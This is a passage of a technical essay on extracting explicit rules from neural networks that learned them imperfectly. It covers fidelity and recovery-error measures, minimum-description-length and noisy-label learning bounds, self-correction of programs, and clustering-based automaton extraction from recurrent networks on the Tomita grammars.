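# Recovering an intended rule from a model that learned it only approximately

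## The intended rule, the learned function and the extracted rule

A machine-learning model can learn a rule from inputs labeled according to that rule. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match most of the labels. The learned function usually agrees with the intended rule on most inputs and differs from it on the rest. Recovering the intended rule means working back from this imperfect model to an explicit statement of what produced the labels, which may be a grammar, a formula, a short program, or the goal a trainer had in mind for an agent. The model is the analyst's main evidence, but part of that evidence is wrong, so a sufficiently careful description of the model will include its mistakes.

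### A network trained on strings without "000"

One simple rule accepts a string of 0s and 1s unless it contains three 0s in a row, so 10010 passes and 100010 fails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, taught this rule to a recurrent neural network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of internal numbers after each symbol. Training means running labelled strings through the network many times and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to move the output towards the label. An epoch is one pass through the training strings. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled strings not used in training, and generalization is the ability to answer correctly on such unseen inputs.

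All the training and test strings had between 3 and 15 symbols. After 40 epochs, the network's accuracy was 100% on the test strings but only about 1% on 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of that length avoid 000, so the network should have rejected almost all of them, but it accepted about 99%.

Wang and colleagues then extracted a finite automaton from the same network, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. It classified all the long strings correctly, but a machine that rejected everything would have done the same. The state diagrams are better evidence. The automaton drawn for this grammar accepts the right strings, but it has five states where the true machine has four. The extra state enforces a minimum length of three symbols because the training set had no shorter strings.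 Extraction therefore removed the network's failure on long strings but kept a restriction that came from the training data. An automaton extracted ten epochs earlier, when the network already had 99% test accuracy, classified only 0.2% of the long strings correctly.

### Distances between the three

In the example, the intended rule, f*, produced the labels. The learned function, f̂, is what the trained network computes, including its errors. The extracted rule, g, is the explicit rule the analyst writes down after studying f̂.

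The distance d(a, b) between two rules is the probability that they give different answers on a random input. It depends on the input distribution. For example, the network above is at distance 0 from f* on the short test strings and about 0.99 on the long ones. Fidelity is 1 − d(g, f̂), the rate at which the extracted rule agrees with the network. Recovery error is d(g, f*). Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, define information gain as d(f̂, f*) divided by d(g, f*). A value above 1 means the extracted rule is closer to the intended rule than the network is.

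Wherever g and f* disagree, f̂ must disagree with at least one of them. Hence the triangle inequality:

d(g, f*) ≤ d(g, f̂) + d(f̂, f*)

By the same reasoning, d(g, f*) is at least the difference between the two distances on the right. Suppose a network is wrong on 4% of inputs. A rule that copies it perfectly is wrong on the same 4%, while the intended rule has a fidelity of only 96%. Another rule with the same fidelity might differ from the network only where the network is right, and it would then be wrong on 8% of inputs.

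For rules that answer only yes or no, an exact formula is available. Let c be the probability of drawing an input on which f̂ is wrong and g departs from it. Then

d(g, f*) = d(f̂, f*) + d(g, f̂) − 2c

and g improves on the learner exactly when more than half of its departures land on the learner's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues' experiments provide measured values. They generated random automata to serve as f*, corrupted the automata's answers, and ran a standard automaton-learning algorithm on the corrupted device, which stands in for a trained network. In one series, they flipped each answer with a small fixed probability. In another, they made the device also accept any string for which a running count ended at zero or below, so that its errors followed a rule. The last column below applies the formula to their averages.

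| Error in the device | d(f̂, f*) | d(g, f̂) | d(g, f*) | Information gain | Share of g's departures that fix a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.01 | 0.13320 | 0.12625 | 0.07 | 6% |
| Random flips | 0.0025 | 0.00568 | 0.00333 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Random flips | 0.001 | 0.00103 | 0.00006 | 15.8 | 96% |
| Counting rule | 0.00245 | 0.00262 | 0.00396 | 0.62 | 21% |

At the lowest noise level, the extracted automaton disagreed with the device about as often as the device was wrong, and it corrected nearly all of the device's errors. At 1% noise, the algorithm undid about 85% of the flips but introduced so many new errors that the automaton was wrong about twelve times as often as the device. For the counting rule, the automaton was closer to the faulty device than to the intended rule.

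Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that a rule with 100% fidelity is only as accurate as its network, so anyone who wants an accurate rule should stop scoring fidelity. The argument against perfect fidelity is sound, but dropping the measure altogether goes too far for an analyst who has no true labels, because fidelity still puts a lower bound on a rule's error and so can exclude candidates. If the network is wrong on 4% of inputs, a rule with 80% fidelity is wrong on at least 16%.

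### Why the learned function misses

Noisy labels are one cause of differences between the learned function and the intended rule. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition (add two numbers, keep the remainder after division by a third), using half of all possible pairs and replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularization, the network reproduced the wrong labels but was still close to 100% right on pairs it had not seen, so it was wrong on about 17% of all pairs. This error is random, and no short description captures it. With enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the network returned the true sum even for the corrupted examples. Its accuracy on its own training labels fell to about 65%, while its test accuracy was 100%. Labels from annotators who share a bias instead produce systematic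 error, which follows a rule of its own, and a network can learn that rule as readily as the intended one.

Too little training leaves a mixture of the two. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained networks on strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton and tested them on all strings of up to 15 symbols. The networks erred on 0.84% of the test strings after training on 1,000 strings, 9.74% after 300, 38% after 100 and 58% after 50. The networks trained on 1,000 strings erred more often on longer strings, reaching 4.61% at 100 symbols, because their internal states became less stable as the string went on. The smallest extracted automaton that fitted the training strings erred on 0.01% of the strings of up to 15 symbols with 1,000 training strings, 3.21% with 300, 38% with 100 and 40% with 50. The information gain, which is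 the networks' error rate divided by the automaton's, was therefore around 80 with 1,000 strings, 3 with 300 and about 1 with 100, where the automaton was no closer to the intended rule than the networks were. With 50 strings it was about 1.5, even though the automaton was wrong on 40% of the test strings, so the gain can be above 1 when almost none of the intended rule has been recovered.

A network may also be too small to represent the rule reliably, in which case it would probably make systematic errors by merging cases that the rule keeps apart. Wang and colleagues built networks with nine hidden units that scored 100% on short strings, but two automata extracted from them were incorrect, with 93% and 98% accuracy on the same strings. On longer strings, these automata made fewer errors than their networks. This is partly because nearly all long strings should be rejected, and the incorrect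 automata rejected most of them.

The hardest cause to detect is training data that fit more than one rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the training examples were bracket sequences that fit both a rule that brackets nest properly and a rule that opening and closing brackets occur in equal numbers. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule, and the training set contained nothing like it. On such out-of-distribution sequences, a model that had learned nesting scored 100% and a model that had learned counting scored 0%. The counting model's error is entirely systematic, so an analyst has no scattered mistakes to clean up, and a faithful extraction would return a tidy rule that the trainer did not intend.

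Whether a model learns the rule also depends partly on chance. *The two clocks and the innovation window*, a 2026 study of when generative models learn rules, includes repeated runs that differ only in their random seed. Near the smallest amount of data from which the rule can be learned, two of three runs of one architecture learned it, and the third memorised more of its examples instead. An analyst with a single trained model cannot tell from its training data alone which of these outcomes occurred.

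Large language models are also inconsistent from one answer to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeatedly asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini the same questions and split the error into bias (a stable preference for a wrong answer) and variance (scatter among answers). The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This variance is measured across repeated answers to one question, whereas random error in the sense used here is measured across inputs. Pooling several answers to each question before extraction reduces the variance. The stable errors that remain may be random or systematic across questions.

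### What the analyst has, and why study the model at all

An analyst who can see only a model's outputs can still choose its inputs. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik did this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, using a network to label examples for a decision tree (a branching series of tests on the input). Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of examples towards the tips of the branches. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generated new inputs there and labelled them with the network's answers, so that each branching was based on at least 1,000 examples.

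A network's weights and internal activations can hold information that its outputs don't show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly randomised labels until most had memorised them. They then classified new images by comparing a hidden layer's activity with the typical activity for each class. In all but one network, at least one layer gave significantly better accuracy on the true labels than the network's own output, in one case more than double. They computed the typical activity from the corrupted labels, so the improvement did not come from clean data. Access to internals also matters for speed. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, extraction by queries alone becomes extremely slow for networks that process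 complicated data.

The analyst can check candidate rules against the training data, as Omlin and Giles did when they discarded every automaton that misclassified a training string. The data also show which kinds of input the network had no examples of, such as strings of one or two symbols. Knowing the training procedure, including how long it ran, how noisy the labels were and whether it used weight decay, helps the analyst judge which kind of error to expect.

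Someone who has the data could fit a rule to it directly, since the network has no information about f* beyond what the data, the architecture and the training procedure put there. Omlin and Giles themselves grant that recurrent networks may not be the best tool for learning grammars. The reasons for going through the model are practical. The data and the original specification may be lost, which is the situation Ye and colleagues consider. Training may already have filtered out noise, as in the modular addition networks. The analyst can also use the model to label as many new inputs as they like. On a heart-disease data set, the trees Craven and Shavlik extracted from a network were right on 81.8% of test cases, compared with 71.0% for trees that a standard algorithm fitted to the data alone and 84.5% for the network itself. On all four of their data sets, the extracted trees were more accurate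 than the directly fitted trees but less accurate than the network.

### Explaining a network and recovering its target

TREPAN's stated task was to classify inputs the same way as the network, which was the usual aim of the period. Zhou traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted if-then rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's conclusions. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik wanted rules that experts could understand and that closely reproduced the network's accuracy. Fidelity became a standard measure, and the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) still lists it among the field's main concepts. Recovery of the generating rule was mostly a side result. Zhou cites six papers, from 1993 to 2003, in which extracted rules generalized better than their networks.

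In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a ten-state grammar and, without looking at it, trained networks on 1,000 of its strings. They then extracted automata from the networks and picked a small one that recurred across networks and settings. This automaton matched the hidden grammar exactly, although every network made some errors, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 test strings.

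Zhou proposed separate names for the two projects. Rule extraction "using" neural networks aims to produce an accurate rule, while rule extraction "for" neural networks aims to understand the network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) extends the distinction to opaque models of any kind. For someone who will keep using the network, a rule more accurate than the network is a defect, because it misdescribes the system in use.

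## How knowledge of a rule's form can correct a learner's errors

To recover f* rather than copy f̂, an analyst has to reject some of the learner's outputs. Without true labels, the grounds for doing so usually come from a belief about the form of f*: that it is short, that it belongs to a known list of candidates, or that its values at different inputs satisfy an equation. Each belief leads to its own method of correction, and these methods differ greatly in how well they handle systematic errors.

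### Charging for exceptions

Suppose an analyst wants to record, in as few bits as possible, how the learner answered 1,000 known inputs. One way is to write down a rule and then list the inputs on which the learner departs from it. This is a two-part code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents as the most direct form of the minimum description length principle: choose the rule that makes the total shortest. In the version that Zhu and Srebro (2025) analyse in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, a rule g that misses k of the learner's m answers has the total length

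|g| + log₂ C(m, k)

where |g| is the length of the rule in bits and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of m. A rule that matches the learner on 970 of 1,000 inputs leaves 30 exceptions, and listing them costs about 190 bits, or a little over 6 bits each. A rule that reproduces all 1,000 answers needs no list, but it wins only if it is less than 190 bits longer.

If the 30 errors are random, such a rule almost never exists. It would have to single out those 30 inputs from all other sets of 30, and there are far fewer short descriptions than sets. Fewer than one set in half a million has a description 20 bits shorter than the list. Moving errors into the rule one at a time doesn't help either, because naming one input out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while removing one of the 30 entries shortens the list by only about 5. The simple rule plus its list is therefore the shortest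 description, and the analyst keeps the rule and discards the list. Ye and colleagues proved the stronger result that, when random flips are spread over infinitely many strings, almost surely no program can enumerate the strings that the corrupted device accepts.

Now suppose the learner gives the wrong answer on every string that begins with 10110. One string in 32 begins that way, so the learner again makes about 30 errors in 1,000. A clause that reverses the answer for these strings might take 30 bits, including five to specify 10110. Adding it to the rule saves the 190 bits needed to list the errors as exceptions, so the shortest two-part code includes the clause, and the extracted rule reproduces all of these errors.

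Collecting more of the learner's answers makes this problem worse. In a sample of 167 inputs, the learner would make about five such errors, and listing them would take 30 bits, the same as the clause. The code returns f* for smaller samples and the learner's flawed version for larger ones.

The code also amounts to a simplicity prior, a preference for short rules fixed before the analyst sees any answers. A rule of length |g| has prior probability 2^(−|g|), so each extra bit halves it. As Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) explain in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, the rule with the shortest total length is the most probable if the labels came from a rule whose answers were flipped independently at some constant rate. The method therefore implicitly assumes that errors are independent. The prior also depends on the language in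 which the analyst writes rules. Grammars and formulas have a natural length, but a candidate that is itself a neural network has one only after the analyst rounds its weights, and the precision chosen changes the result.

The chosen rule converges on f* as the sample grows if the errors are independent, although no single sample size is enough for every prior. Zhu and Srebro show that without independence, the code can do worse than copying the learner. If the best simple rule disagrees with the learner on 3% of inputs, the code may choose a rule that disagrees on up to 12.6%, however large the sample. The general limit on this disagreement is 1 − 2^(−H), where H is the length of the exceptions list in bits per input (about 0.194 in this example).

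This failure occurs because a bad rule can match the learner's answers by chance. Suppose an endless numbered list contains bad rules that each disagree with the learner on 11% of inputs, independently of the others. The chance that a given rule matches all 1,000 answers is 0.89 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 2^168. A perfect match is therefore almost certain to appear among the first 2^171 rules. Writing down its number takes about 170 bits plus a small overhead, which is still fewer than the 190 bits needed for the exceptions. If the best simple rule was f*, the lucky rule's recovery error is between 8% and 14% by the triangle inequality. Zhu and colleagues found that Bayesian averaging over many rules has the same failure.

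Zhu and Srebro's remedy is to multiply the rule's length by a factor that grows roughly as √m. For 1,000 inputs the factor is about 32, so the 30-bit clause counts as some 950 bits and the code leaves it out. But if f* accepts half the inputs and takes more than about 25 bits to write, the same factor would also make the code use a constant answer instead of f*. The remedy also guarantees good prediction of the labels rather than recovery of f*. Here the labels are the learner's answers, so with enough data (about 24,000 inputs in this example) the code includes the clause again.

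The exceptions list helps keep random label errors out of the learned rule. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) studies the shortest program that fits every label without such a list. That program has to encode the random errors along with the rule, so it gets some new inputs wrong. With 3% of labels wrong, its error rate on new labels ends up no higher than the same 12.6%.

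### Choosing from a fixed list of candidates

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) assumes a finite hypothesis class of N candidate rules, fixed in advance, that includes the intended rule f*. The analyst draws inputs at random, and each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, independently of the input and the other labels. The analyst then picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels.

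It works because independent errors leave the ranking of the candidates unchanged. A candidate g disagrees with a label either when g is wrong and the label is right, or when g is right and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives a disagreement rate of

η + (1 − 2η) · d(g, f*)

which is smallest for f* itself. With 5% noise, f* disagrees with 5% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 9.5%. The sample only has to be large enough to tell these rates apart for all N candidates at once. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates the resulting bound and proves it:

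m ≥ 2 / (ε² (1 − 2η_b)²) · ln(2N/δ)

Here ε is the recovery error the analyst will tolerate, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and η_b is a known upper limit on the noise rate. For a million candidates, 5% noise, 5% tolerated error and 99% confidence, the first factor is about 988 and the logarithm is about 19.1, so the analyst needs roughly 18,900 labels. The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the confidence at 99%.

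| Candidates | Limit on the noise rate | Tolerated recovery error | Labels sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 5% | 18,900 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 5% | 25,700 |
| 1 million | 25% | 5% | 61,200 |
| 1 million | 45% | 5% | 1.5 million |
| 1 million | 5% | 0.5% | 1.9 million |

Multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand raises the requirement by only about a third. The tolerated error matters much more, and the last row is the relevant one for recovery. If the learner is wrong on 5% of inputs and the analyst tolerates 5% error, the theorem guarantees only a rule about as good as the learner, which is an information gain of 1. A gain of 10 requires a tolerance of 0.5%.

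The bound is also higher than necessary, since Laird later found one that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a similar improvement for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Learning these rules takes far fewer samples when the noise is random than when the errors can take any form.

This result qualifies Zhou's argument against scoring fidelity. If the learner's errors are independent, the candidate with the highest fidelity to the learner is also closest to f*, as long as the list of candidates is restricted enough to exclude f̂.

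The winning candidate's disagreement rate also estimates how often the learner is wrong, without any true labels. Angluin and Laird used this to find the limit η_b. Their procedure starts with a guess of 25% and draws a sample of labels, about 630 if there are a million candidates. If some candidate disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels, the procedure keeps 25% as the limit. Otherwise it raises the guess to 37.5%, then 43.75%, and so on towards one half, drawing a larger sample each time.

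Having enough labels doesn't make the search feasible. Consider rules that accept an input when every feature on some checklist is present. With 100 possible features, there are 2^100 such rules, and about 74,000 labels would be enough to identify a good one. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the checklist with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For this class and some larger ones, they avoided this problem by testing each condition separately instead of testing whole rules.

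A network's errors may break the independence assumption. A deterministic network repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same input, so repeating a query adds no information. Its mistakes also cluster, as they did on longer strings in Omlin and Giles's experiments. Diochnos notes that a trained model used as a labeller can be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the domain. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, both of which the intended rule accepts. Input a comes up 10% of the time and is mislabelled in 60% of cases, while input b comes up 90% of the time and is mislabelled in 48%. The intended rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but a rule that accepts only b disagrees with 47.2%, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements selects the wrong one.

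Knowing a rule's form can correct even some systematic errors, if the learner is right on most of each group of inputs that the form requires to share an answer. For example, a rule on strings of 20 bits might depend only on how many 1s a string contains. The best-fitting rule of this form gives the learner's majority answer for each count. Strings with exactly six 1s make up 3.7% of the total. If the learner is wrong on 40% of those strings and nowhere else, it errs on 1.5% of all inputs, and the majority vote corrects every error. If it is wrong on 60% of them, it errs on 2.2% of all inputs, but the extracted rule is wrong on the whole group and so errs on 3.7%.

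If f* is in the class and there are enough labels, this damage leaves the recovered rule with at most twice the learner's error rate. The intended rule disagrees with the learner on a share η of inputs, so the best-fitting candidate disagrees with the learner on no more than η, and the triangle inequality limits its recovery error to 2η. Diochnos constructs a case for this same class of rules that comes close to the limit, in which an adversary who corrupts slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces a recovery error of at least ε. However, if a coin toss decides whether the adversary may change each label, picking the best-fitting rule still works for any noise rate below one half, even though the adversary chooses which of the permitted labels to flip. So the theorem relies on randomness in where errors can occur.

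### Querying related inputs

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, found a method that needs no assumption about where the errors fall. Their subject was computer programs that are supposed to compute a known function and sometimes fail, but the correction step uses only an equation that the function satisfies. The simplest such equation is linearity:

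f*(x + y) = f*(x) + f*(y)

Let P be a program or trained model that gives the right answer on 99% of inputs. To find f*(x), the analyst picks a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). If both answers are right, the difference is f*(x). Each input is uniformly random on its own, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the trial fails at most 2% of the time. The analyst repeats this with fresh values of r and takes the most common result. With 11 trials, that result can be wrong only if at least six fail, which happens fewer than 3 times in 100 million.

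Suppose f*(x) = 17x, with all arithmetic modulo 1,000, and suppose the learner returns 0 for every x from 500 to 509. These errors are systematic, so asking about 503 directly always gives the wrong answer. With a random shift of r = 212, the analyst instead asks about 715 and 212, gets 155 and 604, and subtracts to obtain −449, which is 551 modulo 1,000, the correct value of 17 × 503. Only 20 of the 1,000 possible values of r would have led to a wrong answer. The random shift makes each query equally likely to land on any input, whatever x is, so the method depends on the total share of errors rather than their location. That share must stay below a quarter so that most trials succeed.

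The analyst needs to know only that f* is linear, not which linear function it is. The corrected answer at x = 1 is 17, which determines the whole rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a linear function on n-bit strings, added position by position modulo 2, is determined by its values on the n strings that contain a single 1. With 100 positions, 11 trials per value and two queries per trial, 2,200 queries are enough. These functions are the parities, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Diochnos reports that learning parities efficiently from randomly drawn examples with random label errors is widely believed to be impossible. Cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty. An analyst who can choose the inputs avoids the difficulty, provided that the learner is right often enough.

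The same idea extends beyond linear functions. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives the general condition, random self-reducibility: the answer at x must be easy to compute from the answers at several inputs that are each random. For multiplication, the analyst splits both numbers at random into two parts and adds up the four partial products. If the program errs on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four are right at least three quarters of the time. A quadratic function over a prime modulus satisfies

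f*(x) = 3f*(x + r) − 3f*(x + 2r) + f*(x + 3r)

and a polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries per trial. According to *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996), correction works if the error rate is at most 1/(4(d + 1)), so a learner that errs on 1% of inputs is good enough for degrees up to 24.

The error rate in these results is the rate on uniformly random inputs, and a trained network may be wrong on most of those even if it is right on 99% of the inputs it normally receives. The network trained on short strings without 000, for example, was wrong on most long strings drawn uniformly. This can be a serious obstacle, because self-correction would then have too few right answers to work with. Self-correction also needs an equation linking the rule's values at random inputs, and no such equation is known for many rules that people want to recover, such as rules about sentences or images.

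A companion procedure, the self-test, checks whether the learner is close enough to the assumed form. For linearity, the analyst draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A learner that is wrong on 1% of inputs fails at most 3% of these checks. A function that fails only a small share δ of them agrees with some linear function on all but about 2δ of inputs, but that linear function may not be the intended one. If the learner had computed 18x everywhere instead of 17x, it would pass every check and the correction would return 18x. Warmbrand's tests for specific functions therefore also compare neighbouring inputs. For multiplication modulo R, the analyst checks whether the answer grows by the multiplier when x grows by 1, which is possible only if the multiplier is known.

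### When the assumed form is wrong

These methods all take their answers from the learner and use the assumed form to choose which to reject, so a false assumption can lead them to reject right answers. Suppose the intended rule is 17x + 5 and the learner is right on 99% of inputs. The constant cancels in P(x + r) − P(r), so the vote gives 17x, which is wrong for every input. The self-test would reveal this error, because nearly every check would be off by 5. The analyst could then assume a linear function plus a constant and use P(x + r) − P(r + s) + P(s), where s is a second random number. This expression keeps the constant and fails at most 3% of the time.

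If the intended rule is x² modulo 1,000, the linear correction fails visibly. At x = 3, the trials return 9 + 6r, which takes 500 different values equally often, so no value gets a majority. A model that had learned this rule perfectly would fail about 99% of the linearity checks.

An analyst can also usually detect that a hypothesis class leaves out f* when f* is far from every candidate. Suppose the intended rule accepts a 20-symbol string if its first symbol is 1, but the analyst considers only rules based on the number of 1s. The best of these rules is wrong on 41% of inputs. If the learner makes random errors on 5% of inputs, that rule disagrees with 42% of the learner's answers, so the analyst would estimate the learner's error rate at 42%. Anyone who knows that the learner scored about 95% in training would see that something is wrong with the class.

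When the intended rule has real exceptions, self-correction can introduce errors without any sign that it has done so. Suppose the trainer wanted 17x everywhere except from 500 to 509, where the answer should be 0, and the learner learned this perfectly. It then behaves exactly like the faulty learner in the earlier example, so it gets the same result on the self-test, and self-correction replaces ten right answers with wrong ones. The two-part code has the opposite bias. Given enough data, it adds a short clause for the ten inputs, which is right if the trainer wanted the exception and wrong if the learner invented it. Querying the learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so the analyst needs other evidence to decide whether the exception belongs to f*.

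## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Rules about strings are a convenient test of recovery because an analyst can compare an extracted automaton with the true one state by state. A finite automaton has a start state, a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a list of accepting states. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. The rule against 000 needs four states. Three are accepting states, which correspond to strings that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. A third 0 in a row leads to the fourth state, which is not accepting, and the automaton stays there whatever symbols follow.

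A recurrent network works in a similar way, but its state is a vector of real numbers:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at position t, h_t is the hidden state after that symbol, and F is a function that training adjusts. Another function turns the final hidden state into an answer. Two strings that the intended rule treats alike usually leave the network in slightly different hidden states, so the analyst has to decide which differences matter. In automata theory, two states are the same exactly when they lead to the same answer for every possible continuation of the string. Nobody can check every continuation, and extraction methods differ mainly in what they check instead.

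### Clustering hidden states

Wang and colleagues used a procedure that dates from the 1990s:

1. Run many strings through the trained network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the hidden states into K clusters of nearby vectors. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and it accepts if the network accepts the strings that end there.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, count how often the network moves to each of the other clusters or stays where it is. Keep the commonest transition and drop the rest.
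4. Minimize the automaton by merging states that give the same answer for every continuation.

Steps 2 and 3 remove the network's errors. Minimization makes the automaton smaller without changing its answers. Suppose the hidden state enters the wrong region once in every 1,000 symbols, and each wrong transition makes the answer wrong. The network is then wrong on about 1% of strings with 10 symbols and 18% of strings with 200 symbols. But wrong transitions make up only one in 1,000 of the transitions counted, so step 3 drops them all and the automaton is right at every length.

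Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of true states and that each hidden state is one of these plus Gaussian noise from inaccurate weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true state for any observed vector. They built a correction into the network that pulled each hidden state towards the most probable true state before the next symbol arrived. They trained on 50 to 150 short strings per language and tested on 3,000 new ones. These networks made fewer mistakes than both ordinary recurrent networks and networks whose states Das and Mozer clustered only after training.

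The model covers only noise around the correct states. If a network has learned a wrong transition, that transition is also the most common one, so the automaton copies it. Clustering also cannot separate two states if the network never formed separate regions for them.

### The Tomita grammars

The usual benchmark is a set of seven rules for strings of 0s and 1s, which Tomita proposed in 1982. Their automata have between three and six states. Grammar 3 forbids an odd run of 1s followed directly by an odd run of 0s, grammar 4 forbids 000, and grammar 5 requires the numbers of 0s and 1s to both be even. Wang and colleagues extracted automata at several points during training and scored both the automata and the networks.

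| Grammar | Epochs | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 750 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues label these scores "classification errors", but they cannot be error rates, because 1.0 appears where the text reports 100% accuracy. They are probably not plain accuracies either. Early in training, the networks for grammars 1, 2 and 6 score exactly 0 on their own training strings, although even a network that always gave the same answer would be right on some of them. F1 scores fit much better. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted strings that belong to the language and the share of strings in the language that the machine accepts. A machine that accepts everything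 has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the strings belong to the language and 0.50 if a third do. The early automata have exactly these scores for grammar 5, where half the long test strings belong to the language, and grammar 6, where about a third do.

A score of 1.0 is perfect whether the scores are accuracies or F1 scores, but a low score means something different in each case. If the 0.01 for grammar 4 is an accuracy, the network accepted about 99% of the long strings. If it is an F1 score, nearly all the long strings the network accepted most likely contained 000, but the score does not show how many it accepted. The automaton's 1.0 is also stronger evidence if it is an F1 score, because a machine that rejected everything would score 0.

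Grammar 3 is the clearest case of the extracted automaton correcting the network. After 10 epochs, the network scored 0.09 on long strings, while the automaton was already correct. The network's score later rose to 1.0 and then fell to 0.86, but the automaton stayed correct. It seems that the network learned the right transitions early and that its remaining errors came from failing to keep its states stable over 200 symbols.

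On grammar 5, extraction failed until the network stopped making mistakes. From 600 to 750 epochs, the automaton scored the same as a machine that accepts every string, so it had recovered nothing. At 800 epochs, the network and the automaton were both perfect. Wang and colleagues point out that under this grammar, changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes the string unacceptable. They think training was stuck and the hidden states had not yet separated. Grammar 6 followed the same pattern. On grammar 7, the automaton was much worse than the network for a while, scoring 0.002 on test strings after 40 epochs when the network scored 0.94.

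The number of clusters, K, also affects whether extraction succeeds. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks per grammar from random starting vectors and extracted an automaton from each with every K from 3 to 15. All 130 attempts succeeded on grammar 1 and half succeeded on grammar 3, and the average success rate over the seven grammars was 75%. Results were poor for most grammars when K was below 8. With too few clusters, two true states share a cluster and step 3 deletes a correct transition as if it were a slip. Extra clusters do little harm because minimization merges them, so an analyst who does not know the size of the true automaton should choose a large K.

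### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that clustering can produce automata that are not in the network. His example is a network with three hidden units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, the network output A for some points and B for others, and after 50 steps the points had spread over the whole region that the network can reach. The network is deterministic, but an observer who treats the ball as one state sees the same state lead to different states. A finer partition only delays this problem. Step 3 would hide it by keeping only one of the transitions, so the resulting automaton would misdescribe the network.

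Kolen also argued that the observer's choice of regions determines what kind of machine the observer finds. He considered a point that moves around a circle at constant speed and is sampled at regular intervals. If the observer records only whether the point is on the left or the right, the sequences produced across many speeds form a language that a context-free grammar can describe. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces a language that needs a more powerful, context-sensitive grammar.

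The theoretical reply is that a network that reliably carries out an automaton's computation cannot behave like Kolen's example, because its hidden states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the automaton's states. Casey (1996) developed this theory in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* and offered it as a framework for understanding extraction. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed that networks can become true finite automata if they are trained long enough, because their hidden states settle into stable patterns.

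Wang and colleagues trained a new network from each of ten random starting vectors per grammar, and extraction mostly worked from all of them. They offered this as an empirical reply to Kolen, but it answers him only in part, because he was concerned with nearby hidden states that drift apart within one network. Their results do show that such drift did not prevent extraction in networks that had learned the Tomita grammars.

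Kolen's own concession matters more for recovery than either reply. He wrote that a network's actual dynamics may not matter if the engineer uses it only to obtain a finite state machine and then discards it. An analyst who wants f* is in that position, because an automaton that misdescribes the network can still be the intended rule. The point about the observer's choice still applies, however, because clustering always returns a finite automaton, even when no finite automaton can express the intended rule.

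### How automata form during training

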